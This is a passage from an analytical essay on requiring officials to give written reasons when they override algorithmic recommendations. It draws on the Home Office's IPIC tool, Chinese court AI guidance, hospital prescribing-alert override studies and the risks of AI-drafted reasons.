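On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. In the complaint, described in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), the charity argues that the duty to justify only rejections is a "design nudge" that breaches the fairness principle in data-protection law. It also argues that human review is so limited in places that the tools may in effect be making decisions alone, which Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation restricts. The legal test is meaningful human involvement, which requires a person to take part in the decision rather than merely pass on the tool's output. The charity wants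 the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools or at least make the processing lawful.

The complaint draws mostly on documents about the tools' design, which can't show how caseworkers behave. The charity's press release includes some evidence about practice from Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at Duncan Lewis, who says officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, including in cases of people in immigration detention. He represents people affected by the tool and gives no figures. His account fits what one would expect from a duty to explain only rejections, and when officials give no reasons, his clients have no reasoning to contest. It doesn't show that the officials were wrong to accept, or that they would have rejected more often if accepting and rejecting had required the same work.

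The Home Office had already answered this kind of criticism in the freedom-of-information case, about ten months before the complaint. It told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if they think the action is inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It added that accepting a recommendation has no automatic effect, because a member of staff still has to enter the action in the main casework system.

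Each of these points answers part of the objection. Encouragement from managers may reduce the blame that officials expect for a rejection, which would lower the threshold in the formula from 0.76 towards 0.7, but it does not reduce the effort of rejecting. The extra data entry means that accepting takes more effort than a single click, and if that extra effort counts as 1 in the formula, the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.65. But officials can type an accepted action into another system without checking again whether it is right.

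The absence of acceptance targets is less reassuring if officials have to get through a certain number of cases. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one minute and rejecting it takes five. An official with 60 recommendations can accept them all in an hour, but needs two hours if she rejects 15. A manager who wants the list cleared quickly therefore puts pressure on her to accept, even without setting a target for acceptances. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" but gives no figures, so it is unclear how much pressure officials are under.

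The regulator published its decision on the freedom-of-information case on 11 November 2024, the same day as the Guardian's report. It accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But the case was about whether the department could keep the redacted passages secret, and the regulator did not assess whether requiring reasons only for rejections is fair. The 2025 complaint raised that question. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the Information Commissioner is investigating. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), lists no decision.

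The investigation could be more useful if it went beyond the documents. The tabs in the user guide already count acceptances and rejections, so the Home Office could presumably compile the overall figures easily. A high acceptance rate would prove little, because officials ought to accept good recommendations. A better test would be to give experienced caseworkers a sample of accepted cases without telling them what IPIC had recommended. If they chose the same action almost every time, the duty would be doing little harm. The Home Office told the requester that it checks a random sample of data from its rules or features every year, but as described, those checks cover the tool's recommendations, not whether officials accept too many of them.

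A push towards agreement is worse if the tool is biased. An earlier Home Office tool for sorting visa applications rated each one red, amber or green for risk, based on nationality and other factors, according to EIN. In 2020 the department agreed to withdraw it under threat of litigation, according to Privacy International. If officials had needed to give written reasons only when they treated a red application as low-risk, an applicant rated red partly because of their nationality would have depended on an official willing to do the extra work. IPIC also allows filtering by nationality, which Privacy International argues may amount to direct discrimination. If it does, the extra work of rejecting a recommendation would fall most heavily on officials trying to correct that discrimination.

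### China's courts

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in July 2022 that Chinese judges had to consult the courts' AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The published rules of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, are milder. The duty as reported would be one-sided, because judges would have to explain only their rejections, and it would apply nationwide to people whose independence is supposed to matter.

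In 2020 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on searching for similar cases, which Chinese judges do with software. The guidance requires a search in certain situations, such as when the law has no clear rule on the point or when a court's president asks for a search. If a prosecutor or a party relies on a "guiding case", a past judgment that the Supreme People's Court has selected as a model, the judge must also say in the new judgment whether the court is following it and why. Unlike the duty in the newspaper's report, this one arises from a lawyer's argument rather than a disagreement with software, and it applies whether or not the court follows the earlier case.

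The court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields*, from December 2022, go further in protecting judges. They say that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge and that its results are only for reference. Judges may choose whether to use it, may stop at any time, and are responsible for the judgment. A general duty to justify rejecting the software's advice is hard to reconcile with this freedom to stop using it. The newspaper may have been describing how some courts' software worked before these opinions appeared, or some courts may be stricter in practice than the national rules.

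The same opinions also support software that warns when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. Such an alert can turn into a duty to explain. If only the judge sees it, she can read it and carry on, but if it also goes to the head of her division, she can expect a question and will probably prepare her answer before she signs the judgment. She then faces both the effort of explaining and the risk of blame in the formula, although no rule mentions either.

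Alerts push judges to follow earlier cases, because they notify superiors of a judgment that departs from those cases but not of an unjust sentence copied from 50 of them. Making judges solely responsible does not by itself push them either way, since they answer for a wrong judgment whether or not it matches the earlier cases.

Alerts still have some merit. A defendant who gets six years for an offence that usually brings three has good reason to want somebody to ask why. But a judge who has sound reasons for giving six years, or one, may give four because that is easier than explaining her choice.

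### A list of reasons can work as a rule

So far the effort of overriding has been the same whatever the official's reason is. A fixed list changes that. Imagine that Marsh's screen offers only these reasons for an override:

- The tool did not have relevant information.
- The tool's information is wrong.
- A supervisor has instructed me.

A man has three missed court dates, all from more than ten years ago, when he was homeless. The tool recommends detention. Its records are correct, but Marsh thinks it gives old missed dates too much weight. No reason on the list fits that objection. She can agree with the recommendation, or she can tick "relevant information" and write about the homelessness, which is only partly honest because she would have much the same objection if he had never been homeless.

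Whoever wrote the list has in effect barred officers from overriding the tool on the ground that it weighs the facts wrongly. That may be sensible. Officers who reweigh familiar facts are doing what the clinicians in Dawes and colleagues' review did badly, while an officer with new information may have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the tool doesn't consider. But the rule affects who goes to jail, so an agency that adopts it should do so openly and give reasons. If the rule comes from a drop-down menu that a contractor drafted before the software went live, nobody may have deliberately chosen it. Mulligan and Bamberger make this complaint about the purchase of such tools, and it applies equally to the menu.

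Adding "other" to the list helps less than it seems to, because an agency can make some reasons take much more work to give than others. Suppose a listed reason takes Marsh 1 unit of effort, while "other" requires a paragraph of text and a countersignature, and takes 6. With A and R at 10, she overrides for a listed reason if she is more than 55 per cent sure that the tool is wrong, but for any other reason only if she is more than 80 per cent sure. Unlisted reasons will therefore seldom appear in the agency's files, even though they are allowed. The agency may then conclude from the files that the list covers nearly everything, and remove "other".

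Limiting the possible decisions has a similar effect. According to Privacy International, officials who review ankle tags using the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool can only accept or reject its recommendation. The tool typically recommends keeping the tag or moving the person to a hand-held device that takes fingerprints several times a day. An official who thought the person needed no monitoring would seem to have no option for saying so. Computer Weekly reports Home Office figures of more than 1,700 such reviews in 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. At that rate, even a small gap in the options would affect a fair number of people.

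The Home Office has also kept parts of the IPIC guides secret, including factors that caseworkers consider, such as the barriers to removing a person. It argues that people who knew the factors would arrange their affairs to fit them, which is a real risk with any published criterion. But if the tick-boxes for rejecting a recommendation follow the same factors, a migrant's lawyer has to persuade an official to tick a box the lawyer has never seen.

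Besides being quick to use and easy to count, lists discourage reasons that nobody should act on, such as liking the man's uncle. An agency can keep most of these advantages and avoid the hidden rule by including the option "I weigh the same facts differently" and making it no more work to choose than the others. It would then learn how often its officers disagree with the tool in this way. If it wants to forbid such overrides, it can say so and defend the rule.

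### When the push is intended

Supporters can accept nearly all of this arithmetic and still defend the duty. They want Marsh to override less readily than the clinicians in Dawes and colleagues' review did, and a threshold above 0.5 is one way to achieve that. The formula also helps their case, because the overrides that the duty removes are the ones Marsh was least sure about. If her confidence is any guide to her accuracy, a larger share of those would have been mistakes than of the overrides she still makes.

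The tool's accuracy alone doesn't support this reply, however, because p already takes it into account. If Marsh knows that the tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, she should start each file by assuming a probability of 0.2 that it is wrong. To raise that to 0.5, she needs evidence that is four times as likely to turn up when the tool is wrong as when it is right. A cast on a leg easily meets that standard, but a hunch rarely does. A threshold of 0.7 would require evidence more than nine times as likely. An officer who properly accounts for the tool's accuracy doesn't need this higher threshold, and it will prevent her from making some beneficial overrides.

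The argument for pushing officers towards agreement is that most of them give the tool's recommendation too little weight. Suppose that when an officer feels 70 per cent sure the tool is wrong, it is wrong only half the time. If she did not have to give reasons, she would override it whenever she felt more than 50 per cent sure, and many of those overrides would be mistakes. If the effort of writing a reason deters her from overriding unless she feels more than 70 per cent sure, it offsets her overconfidence, and she overrides only when the tool is more likely to be wrong than right.

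With these numbers the correction happens to be exact. If the burden of giving a reason were 1, the correction would be too small, and if it were 8, she would need to be 90 per cent sure before overriding the tool and would leave many of its mistakes uncorrected. The burden is also the same for every officer. An officer who is right 60 per cent of the time when he feels 60 per cent sure would have improved on the tool, but the duty stops him as well. An agency can reduce this problem by training officers on the tool's record or by showing them how their past overrides turned out. Both improve an officer's estimate of p, whereas the duty changes only how large p has to be.

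Supporters have a stronger case where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Allegheny County's countersignature rule applies when a call worker wants to close a high-scoring call, so it pushes only towards visiting the family. If missing a child in danger is far worse than making an unnecessary visit, the county may reasonably want call workers to hesitate before closing such a call, even if this leads to some unnecessary visits. A county that takes this view can state it and let residents debate the balance. A uniform duty to explain every override reflects no such judgment, because it takes as much work to release someone against the tool's advice as to detain them against it.

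The reply fits IPIC poorly. Nobody can score IPIC the way Meehl scored formulas, because it applies rules about which action to consider next, and no later event shows whether considering removal was correct. The Home Office could instead argue that managers can learn from written rejections which rules produce wrong recommendations. This is a good reason to collect them, but managers would also need to know about wrong recommendations that officials accepted. Asking officials for a short written reason in a few hundred randomly chosen accepted cases would help with that and add little work.

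For tools that make forecasts, an agency can check whether its officers need a push to agree with the tool before it imposes one. For some months, it could ask them to record in every case, without giving reasons, how sure they are that the tool is wrong, from 0 to 100 per cent. It could then check whether the tool was wrong in about 70 per cent of the cases they marked 70 per cent, or closer to 50. In Marsh's work the check would be incomplete, because a man who spends the night in jail cannot miss court or attack anyone outside, so nobody learns whether the tool was right to recommend his release.

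## The objection that the forms become box-ticking

Critics say the forms become box-ticking, meaning that officials complete them without doing the thinking the forms are meant to prompt. If nobody minds what Marsh writes, she can pick the first item on the list, type "risk concerns" and sign. That takes so little effort that it hardly deters her from overriding the tool, but a later reader learns nothing from the form. The two objections are hard to address together, because an agency that makes its form quicker to avoid discouraging overrides also makes box-ticking easier.

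Court cases show that written reasons can become box-ticking. When ordered to give reasons, the trial judge in C.W. responded with a statement that left out the recommendation. But appeals cover only contested decisions, so they can't show how common such statements are. Hospitals have much better figures, because their prescribing software has collected doctors' reasons for overrides for more than twenty years.

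### How prescribing alerts work

Prescribing software checks each new prescription against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows the doctor a warning if one of its rules applies. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe a system in primary-care practices around Boston that sorted warnings about drug interactions into three levels. If the interaction was life-threatening, the system blocked the prescription until the doctor stopped one of the drugs. If it was minor, the warning appeared on the screen without interrupting the doctor. For interactions in between, the doctor could cancel the prescription or override the warning, but had to choose a reason from a list to override it. This middle level resembles Marsh's one-sided duty, since a doctor who cancelled did not have to explain why.

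But an alert applies a single rule, such as one against combining two drugs, whereas Marsh's tool assesses a whole case. Alerts are also far more numerous and more often irrelevant. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals where the software produced more than three alerts for every drug that doctors ordered for inpatients. A doctor who wanted to give nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs that any sensible person would dismiss.

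The hospital figures show what happens when people have to give reasons very often. Marsh gets one recommendation per person, on a question she has to decide anyway, and the fictional Greenriver jail has only four to six overrides a month, so an office like hers could do much better.

### What doctors entered

Alsaidan and colleagues counted every alert at the two hospitals from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730, or 95 per cent. Each time, they had to choose a reason from a menu and could add an explanation in free text.

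| Entry | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Seven other menu options | 228,032 | 5.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The menu of reasons included "No overridden reason selected", so a doctor could meet the requirement without giving a reason. The most popular choice was hardly more informative, because it recorded that a doctor approved the override but not why. Schauer argued that people who give a reason commit themselves to a principle, but a doctor who picked this one committed only to the principle that doctors may override an alert when they approve of doing so.

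The free-text entries were no better. The researchers classed 9,158 of them, or 68 per cent, as meaningless, including "CCCC" and "Gjgfh", and sorted another 4,376 into categories. Some of the meaningful entries said only things like "allowed by doctor". The two counts add up to 73 more than the published total, but about two-thirds of the entries were meaningless whichever total is used.

Most of the overrides nevertheless seem to have been right. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of them against the patients' records and judged 244, or 79 per cent, appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most types of alert, however common each type was, so it doesn't give a rate for the hospitals as a whole. Among warnings about duplicate drugs, which made up four-fifths of all alerts, 32 of 37 overrides were appropriate. Among "new drug allergy" alerts, only 16 of 37 were. An empty reason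 is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision. But the pharmacists couldn't use the reasons to tell good overrides from bad ones, and had to check the patients' records instead.

A reason can also look sound but be untrue. Slight and colleagues studied alerts from 2009 to 2011, in a system whose managers had already removed many irrelevant warnings and where doctors accepted 40 per cent of the rest. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, 496 in all, and judged 158 (32 per cent) inappropriate. They report this as "over one third", which is slightly too high. The figure may be lower for prescribers who override less.

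The most common reason doctors gave in that sample was "Will monitor as recommended". The researchers checked 121 overrides with this reason that they had judged appropriate, and found that the monitoring had taken place in only 43. Someone reading only the form would have had no reason to question the other 78.

Doctors chose "Other" 98 times but typed an explanation in only 18 of those cases, although the software asked for one. For 70 of the 80 cases without an explanation, the researchers found a possible reason elsewhere in the patient's notes. Those doctors may have had a reason and seen no point in writing it down twice.

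Results vary widely between hospitals. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, including the Boston one. Override rates ranged from 46 to 96 per cent, and the share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. The most common reasons doctors gave were that the patient had tolerated the drugs before and that they "will monitor", a promise the Boston doctors often failed to keep.

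### Comments that explained why the advice failed

A more recent study, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives critics less support. It examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert ran in 15 primary-care clinics for a year from February 2021, and doctors had to accept it, defer it to the next visit or override it with a reason. It appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times and wrote 98 free-text comments, or about one comment for every eight overrides, compared with one for every 314 at the Saudi hospitals.

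Many of the comments were useful despite being only a few words long, though one doctor wrote just "x". "Angioedema to ACE!" meant that the type of drug the alert recommended had once given the patient a dangerous swelling, a clear "broken leg" case for rejecting the recommendation. "Does not have CKD" disputed the diagnosis behind the alert, and "Not PCP" meant that the alert had reached the wrong doctor. Another doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early." The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, and Samal and colleagues came to regard this timing as a major flaw in their design.

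The menu choices are harder to interpret. In 661 of the 742 overrides, the doctor chose an option for doing something later, such as repeating the blood-pressure measurement or reviewing the chart. Samal and colleagues infer that the doctors understood the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait. They may be right, but a doctor can select "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" with one click, and it is the same sort of promise as "will monitor".

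The study did not test why the comments were better than those in Saudi Arabia. The alert concerned one condition and appeared about three times a day across all 15 clinics, so doctors had less reason to tire of it.

### How reasons become empty

The trouble starts with the people who create alerts. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, including some who approve alerts. The approvers said they would much rather warn too often than too seldom, partly because they feared a patient-safety incident or criticism from the hospital's accreditor. They were reluctant to add new alerts, but the hospital seldom changed or retired old ones. An employee who maintained the software considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20 per cent of the time.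 Only 15 of the more than 440 clinicians the researchers contacted took part, and those annoyed by alerts may have been more willing to talk.

Doctors who get too many alerts pay less attention to each. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in New York. For each additional reminder per visit, the clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. These findings are correlations and concern acceptance rather than the quality of reasons, but a doctor who has stopped reading the alerts can't say much about why she disagrees with one.

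She then looks for the quickest way past the window, and the menu often includes one. The Saudi software offered "No overridden reason selected". *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at another hospital gave no reason for 13 per cent of their overrides. In the kidney-disease study, doctors could choose "remind me next visit" without giving a reason. They did so 182 times, sometimes at one visit after another, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some were using it as a workaround.

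Time pressure is an obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept alerts, though annual totals don't show how rushed a clinician was at a particular moment. One clinician in Khan and Schnipper's study admitted to clicking through alerts when entering orders quickly. An alert's timing may therefore matter more than a clinician's overall workload.

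Most reasons also go unread, and people who think nobody reads their comments have little reason to write careful ones. Doctors at the two Saudi hospitals overrode about 4,500 alerts a day. At ten seconds per reason, reading one day's entries would take more than 12 hours. Even where reading is feasible, hospitals tend not to do it. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year, and that reviews of alerts do not typically take such comments into account. At the same pace, one person could read them all in six working weeks. A clinical lead in Boston told Khan and Schnipper that the comments were mostly "very angry", and that the comment box was the only way for users to report what was going wrong.

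*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that overriding can become a habit, and that clinicians may then overlook an alert that could prevent harm. Saudi doctors saw allergy warnings among thousands of pointless ones about duplicate drugs. That may help explain why the pharmacists judged 21 of the 37 "new drug allergy" overrides inappropriate, although the study did not test this.

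Marsh's office is unlikely to match the hospitals' volume, but it could easily have the other problems if the list starts with a vague option, files queue up at the end of the shift and a supervisor signs without reading.

### Reasons drafted by generative AI

Gibberish such as "CCCC" is easy to spot, and a simple filter could reject it. Box-ticking is harder to detect when officials fill in the forms with generative AI, software that writes fluent text on request.

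*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan for unemployment-benefit appeals in Nevada. The state's employment department intended to have a Google AI service read the hearing transcript and the evidence and draft a ruling, which was supposed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign and issue it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. Every claimant would get written reasons, but when the referee agreed, those reasons would come from the software the referee was supposed to check. Disagreeing would also take far more work than agreeing.

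AI drafts can contain plain errors. Pasquale cites a report that staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. A careful reader can catch such mistakes by looking up the law or the quotation. An accurate draft that the official never thought about is much harder to detect.

Pasquale argues that the thinking is part of the official's duty and that she can't delegate it. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a planned bridge near land that some First Nations women regarded as sacred. The law required a minister to consider people's representations, but he had relied on a summary of them. The judges said staff could help him, but he had to know what the representations contained and form his own view. The same reasoning applies to an official who signs a machine's assessment without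 looking at the evidence, although the case didn't involve AI.

Suppose Marsh's software can draft her reasons for an override. She selects "detain", and it produces, "Detention is appropriate in view of the charge and indications of continuing risk to the complainant." The sentence fits the file. It doesn't mention the voicemail, because the recording isn't in the file. Marsh might sign it because she has heard the threat, or because she wants to go home, and a reader couldn't tell which.

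AI help with the wording does little harm if the official has done the thinking first. Marsh could type "voicemail 3.05, says he'll finish this, has key" and let the software turn it into sentences. In a broken-leg case, the decisive fact has to come from the official because the tool doesn't have it. An agency that allows AI drafts could require her to enter that fact before the software writes anything, and keep her original words with the finished version. She could still invent a fact, but she would have to do so without the software's help.

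Pasquale accepts that officials were rubber-stamping decisions long before they had computers. He also cites Adam Samaha, a law professor who thinks rubber-stamping is sometimes a reasonable way to cope with too much work. That is a fair defence of an overworked official, but her signature still isn't evidence that she considered the case.

### Asking for fewer reasons

Supporters can reply that hospitals ask for far too many reasons, and that people would give better ones if the duty applied only to rare, serious cases. A few alerts do seem to cause many of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, produced nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Users overrode the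 worst one 99 per cent of the time. It told them to verify a patient's medications, and it appeared when doctors opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part.

Hospitals can remove some of these alerts. Liu and colleagues report that a review programme at Vanderbilt reduced unnecessary alerts by 15 per cent. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* forecasts that refining alerts in 14 ways and switching four off would eliminate 32 per cent of the irrelevant ones at the hospital it covers. Some useless alerts will remain. Mayo's experts said that several of the most ignored ones existed to satisfy regulators.

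Narrow alerts can get more agreement. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 per cent. The rate varied from 96 per cent in emergency medicine to 43 per cent in rheumatology, so acceptance depended on more than what triggered the alert. These figures don't show whether clinicians gave better reasons when they overrode it.

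Marsh's agency could require a reason for releasing someone whom the tool recommends detaining, or the reverse, but not for changing a weekly telephone check to a fortnightly one. It would have to choose the threshold carefully, because an official doing someone a favour can make a change just small enough not to require a reason.

### Asking for a fact about this case

A supervisor can test a reason by asking whether it would fit equally well in another person's file, as "Risk concerns" would and "Voicemail to former partner, 3.05 p.m. today" would not. The kidney-disease comments suggest that busy people can write a reason this specific in three or four words. The Boston "Other" cases suggest that the relevant fact is often already in the notes, so the form could let an official point to that entry instead of retyping it.

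Alsaidan and colleagues recommend deleting "No overridden reason selected" from the Saudi menu and fitting the remaining options to each type of alert, but they did not test the change. Deleting the option without changing the others might just shift those 1.6 million clicks to "Physician approved override".

Another possibility is to make it embarrassing to leave the explanation blank. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a trial in which some clinicians who prescribed antibiotics for certain respiratory infections had to type a justification, which other clinicians could see in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record would say, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." This gives clinicians a likely reader and a reason not to leave the box blank, though they could still type something meaningless, such as "x".

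Promises need different treatment, because nobody can check "will monitor" on the day a doctor chooses it. The Boston software let doctors order follow-up tests from the same window, but the monitoring took place in only 43 of 121 cases. A reminder on the day the test was due might work better. If Marsh wrote "will check with the former partner tomorrow", the software could add the call to her list for the next morning.

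### Reading a sample

An agency can make careless reasons risky without reading every one. Suppose a supervisor reads one override in ten, chosen at random, and an officer writes ten empty reasons in a year. The chance that all ten go unread is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the supervisor will probably find at least one. An officer who writes only one empty reason will usually get away with it, but a single lapse hardly matters.

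Samaha has doubts about what he calls "thoughtfulness audits" because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to prove, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. The first doubt applies less to override reasons than to decisions in general, because a reviewer can check whether a note contains a specific fact and whether that fact is true without knowing what the official was thinking. In Marsh's case she could listen to the recording. The last doubt is harder to answer, since the head of an agency may not want to know how many of its reasons are empty.

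Software can help with the reading. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4, an AI model, and two physicians summarise the same 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts, who weren't told which summaries were the AI's, rated those 3.4 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' 2.7, and rated the two equally for accuracy. The test was small, and the researchers had already removed comments that were blank or a single letter. A summary can show that 40 officers mentioned the same problem, but not whether any of them was telling the truth. And if officials use AI to draft their reasons and supervisors use it to summarise them, a reason could go from form to report without anyone thinking about it.

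### Sending the reasons back to the people who maintain the tool

The best evidence that override reasons can be useful comes from repairs to faulty alerts. Liu and colleagues describe an alert that suggested insulin for emergency patients. Doctors kept overriding it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin", and researchers found that a logical error made the alert miss some earlier doses. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers used software to pick out important comments, which helped them find malfunctions in 26 per cent of the alert rules.

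Counting overrides would not have revealed the insulin error. At Mayo, overrides of a warning about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. The dashboards showed the rise but not the cause, and staff found no fault in the alert's logic. Al Wahsh and colleagues learned from interviews that several things had contributed, including the end of universal COVID-19 masking at about that time. With a few specific override reasons, they might have found these causes sooner.

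*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to train the tool, which is attractive because each override would then improve later advice. But somebody would still have to read the reasons and decide which are worth learning from. Of the 496 Boston overrides, 158 were inappropriate, and a tool trained on all of them unchecked would learn from those too.

Feedback may also improve the reasons officials give. If Marsh writes "no field for threats" in March and the field appears in May, she has some evidence that her next note will matter.

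### Asking a second person to sign

In theory, a countersignature guarantees that one other person reads each reason. It suits an office with six overrides a month much better than a hospital with 4,500 a day. Allegheny County limits the number of countersignatures by requiring them only for closing its highest-scoring calls.

The hospital studies show how easily approval becomes a stock phrase, although they did not test countersignatures. "Physician approved override" records the approval but not the reason for it. In the Boston study, doctors typed 18 explanations under "Other", and six of these were that another clinician had recommended the drug. That may have been a good reason to prescribe it, but a reader would have to ask the other clinician why they recommended it.

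A supervisor who signs without reading makes an empty reason look better than it is. An agency can make this harder by asking him to record what he checked. Kowalski countersigned Marsh's decision 28 minutes after she made it, and he wrote nothing else in his entry. If he had needed to write one sentence of his own, he might have asked whether anyone had telephoned the former partner.

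## The objection that the wrong person is held responsible

Marsh signed the decision to detain the man, and Kowalski signed the approval. Critics point out that the people who bought the tool, or who left threats out of it, don't sign anything. If the decision turns out badly, Marsh and Kowalski are the obvious people to blame.

How serious this is depends on what it means for an official to "own" a decision. The word can cover three things:

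- Answering for a decision means explaining it to somebody who can question it and act on the answer, which is accountability in Bovens's sense.
- Being blamed for it means that other people think it was her fault, whether or not they are right.
- Being liable for it means that a court can make her pay compensation or impose some other penalty.

An official can be required to answer for a decision without being blamed or liable for it. The trial judge in C.W. had to explain the release but could not have been sued for damages over it, because American judges are immune from such claims over their judicial decisions. Someone who has nothing to explain can also be liable. If Marsh carelessly detains the wrong man, the law in many places makes her employer pay, although only she knows what she was thinking.

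Although an agency can write rules that require only an answer, it can't stop a newspaper from blaming Marsh or a lawyer from reading her note aloud in court.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who work with automated systems can end up protecting the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation.

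One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and switched them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

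Switching off the pumps was a mistaken override. If the operators had recorded a reason, it would presumably have been something like "tank reads full", and an investigator who read that would have checked the instruments first. A written reason can therefore protect the person who signs it, because it records what she was shown when she decided.

Officials need time to write an explanation. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. The pilots responded wrongly, and the plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, though not yet on that plane.

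Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press reported the story, investigators had spent months on inquiries and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the cause. Her article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she thinks they can influence the law.

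Marsh has more control than the pilots had. She can take ten minutes, make a telephone call and reject the recommendation. She is most exposed to unfair blame when she follows it. Suppose there had been no voicemail, she had released the man as the tool advised, and he had attacked his former partner. The headlines would be about the officer who freed him, and hardly anyone would ask who had left threats out of the tool. But Marsh would not have signed a reason for an override, so the blame would come from her position as the person who decides, which she would hold with or without the duty to explain.

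The duty is also unfair in a subtler way, because the file contains an officer's personal explanation when her override goes wrong but nothing comparable when she agrees with a tool that is wrong. Someone who reads a year of these files after a scandal will find plenty of written evidence about officers and very little about the software.

### Does Green's argument reach override reasons?

Green's case against human oversight covers more than signed explanations. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do this reliably, that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable, and that the policies let agencies and vendors escape responsibility. He concludes that agencies should have to justify a tool with evidence before they use it.

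His evidence that people are poor overseers mostly concerns how they use algorithms' advice. They often follow bad advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations of the algorithm reliably fix this. He also finds it odd that an agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

This doesn't settle whether written reasons would help. Green lists "written justification and supervisor approval for any overrides" among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. He also acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors. When applied to written override reasons, this part of his argument therefore rests on results from other arrangements.

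The claim that oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable is better supported. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court worried about errors and bias in a risk score used in sentencing but allowed judges to use it as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change sentences, and needs to be good if it does change them. The judge's discretion did not resolve either problem. An agency could use override reasons in the same way, by telling a worried council that officers sign a written reason for every disagreement. That would be true, but the reasons would not cover cases in which officers agreed with a bad recommendation.

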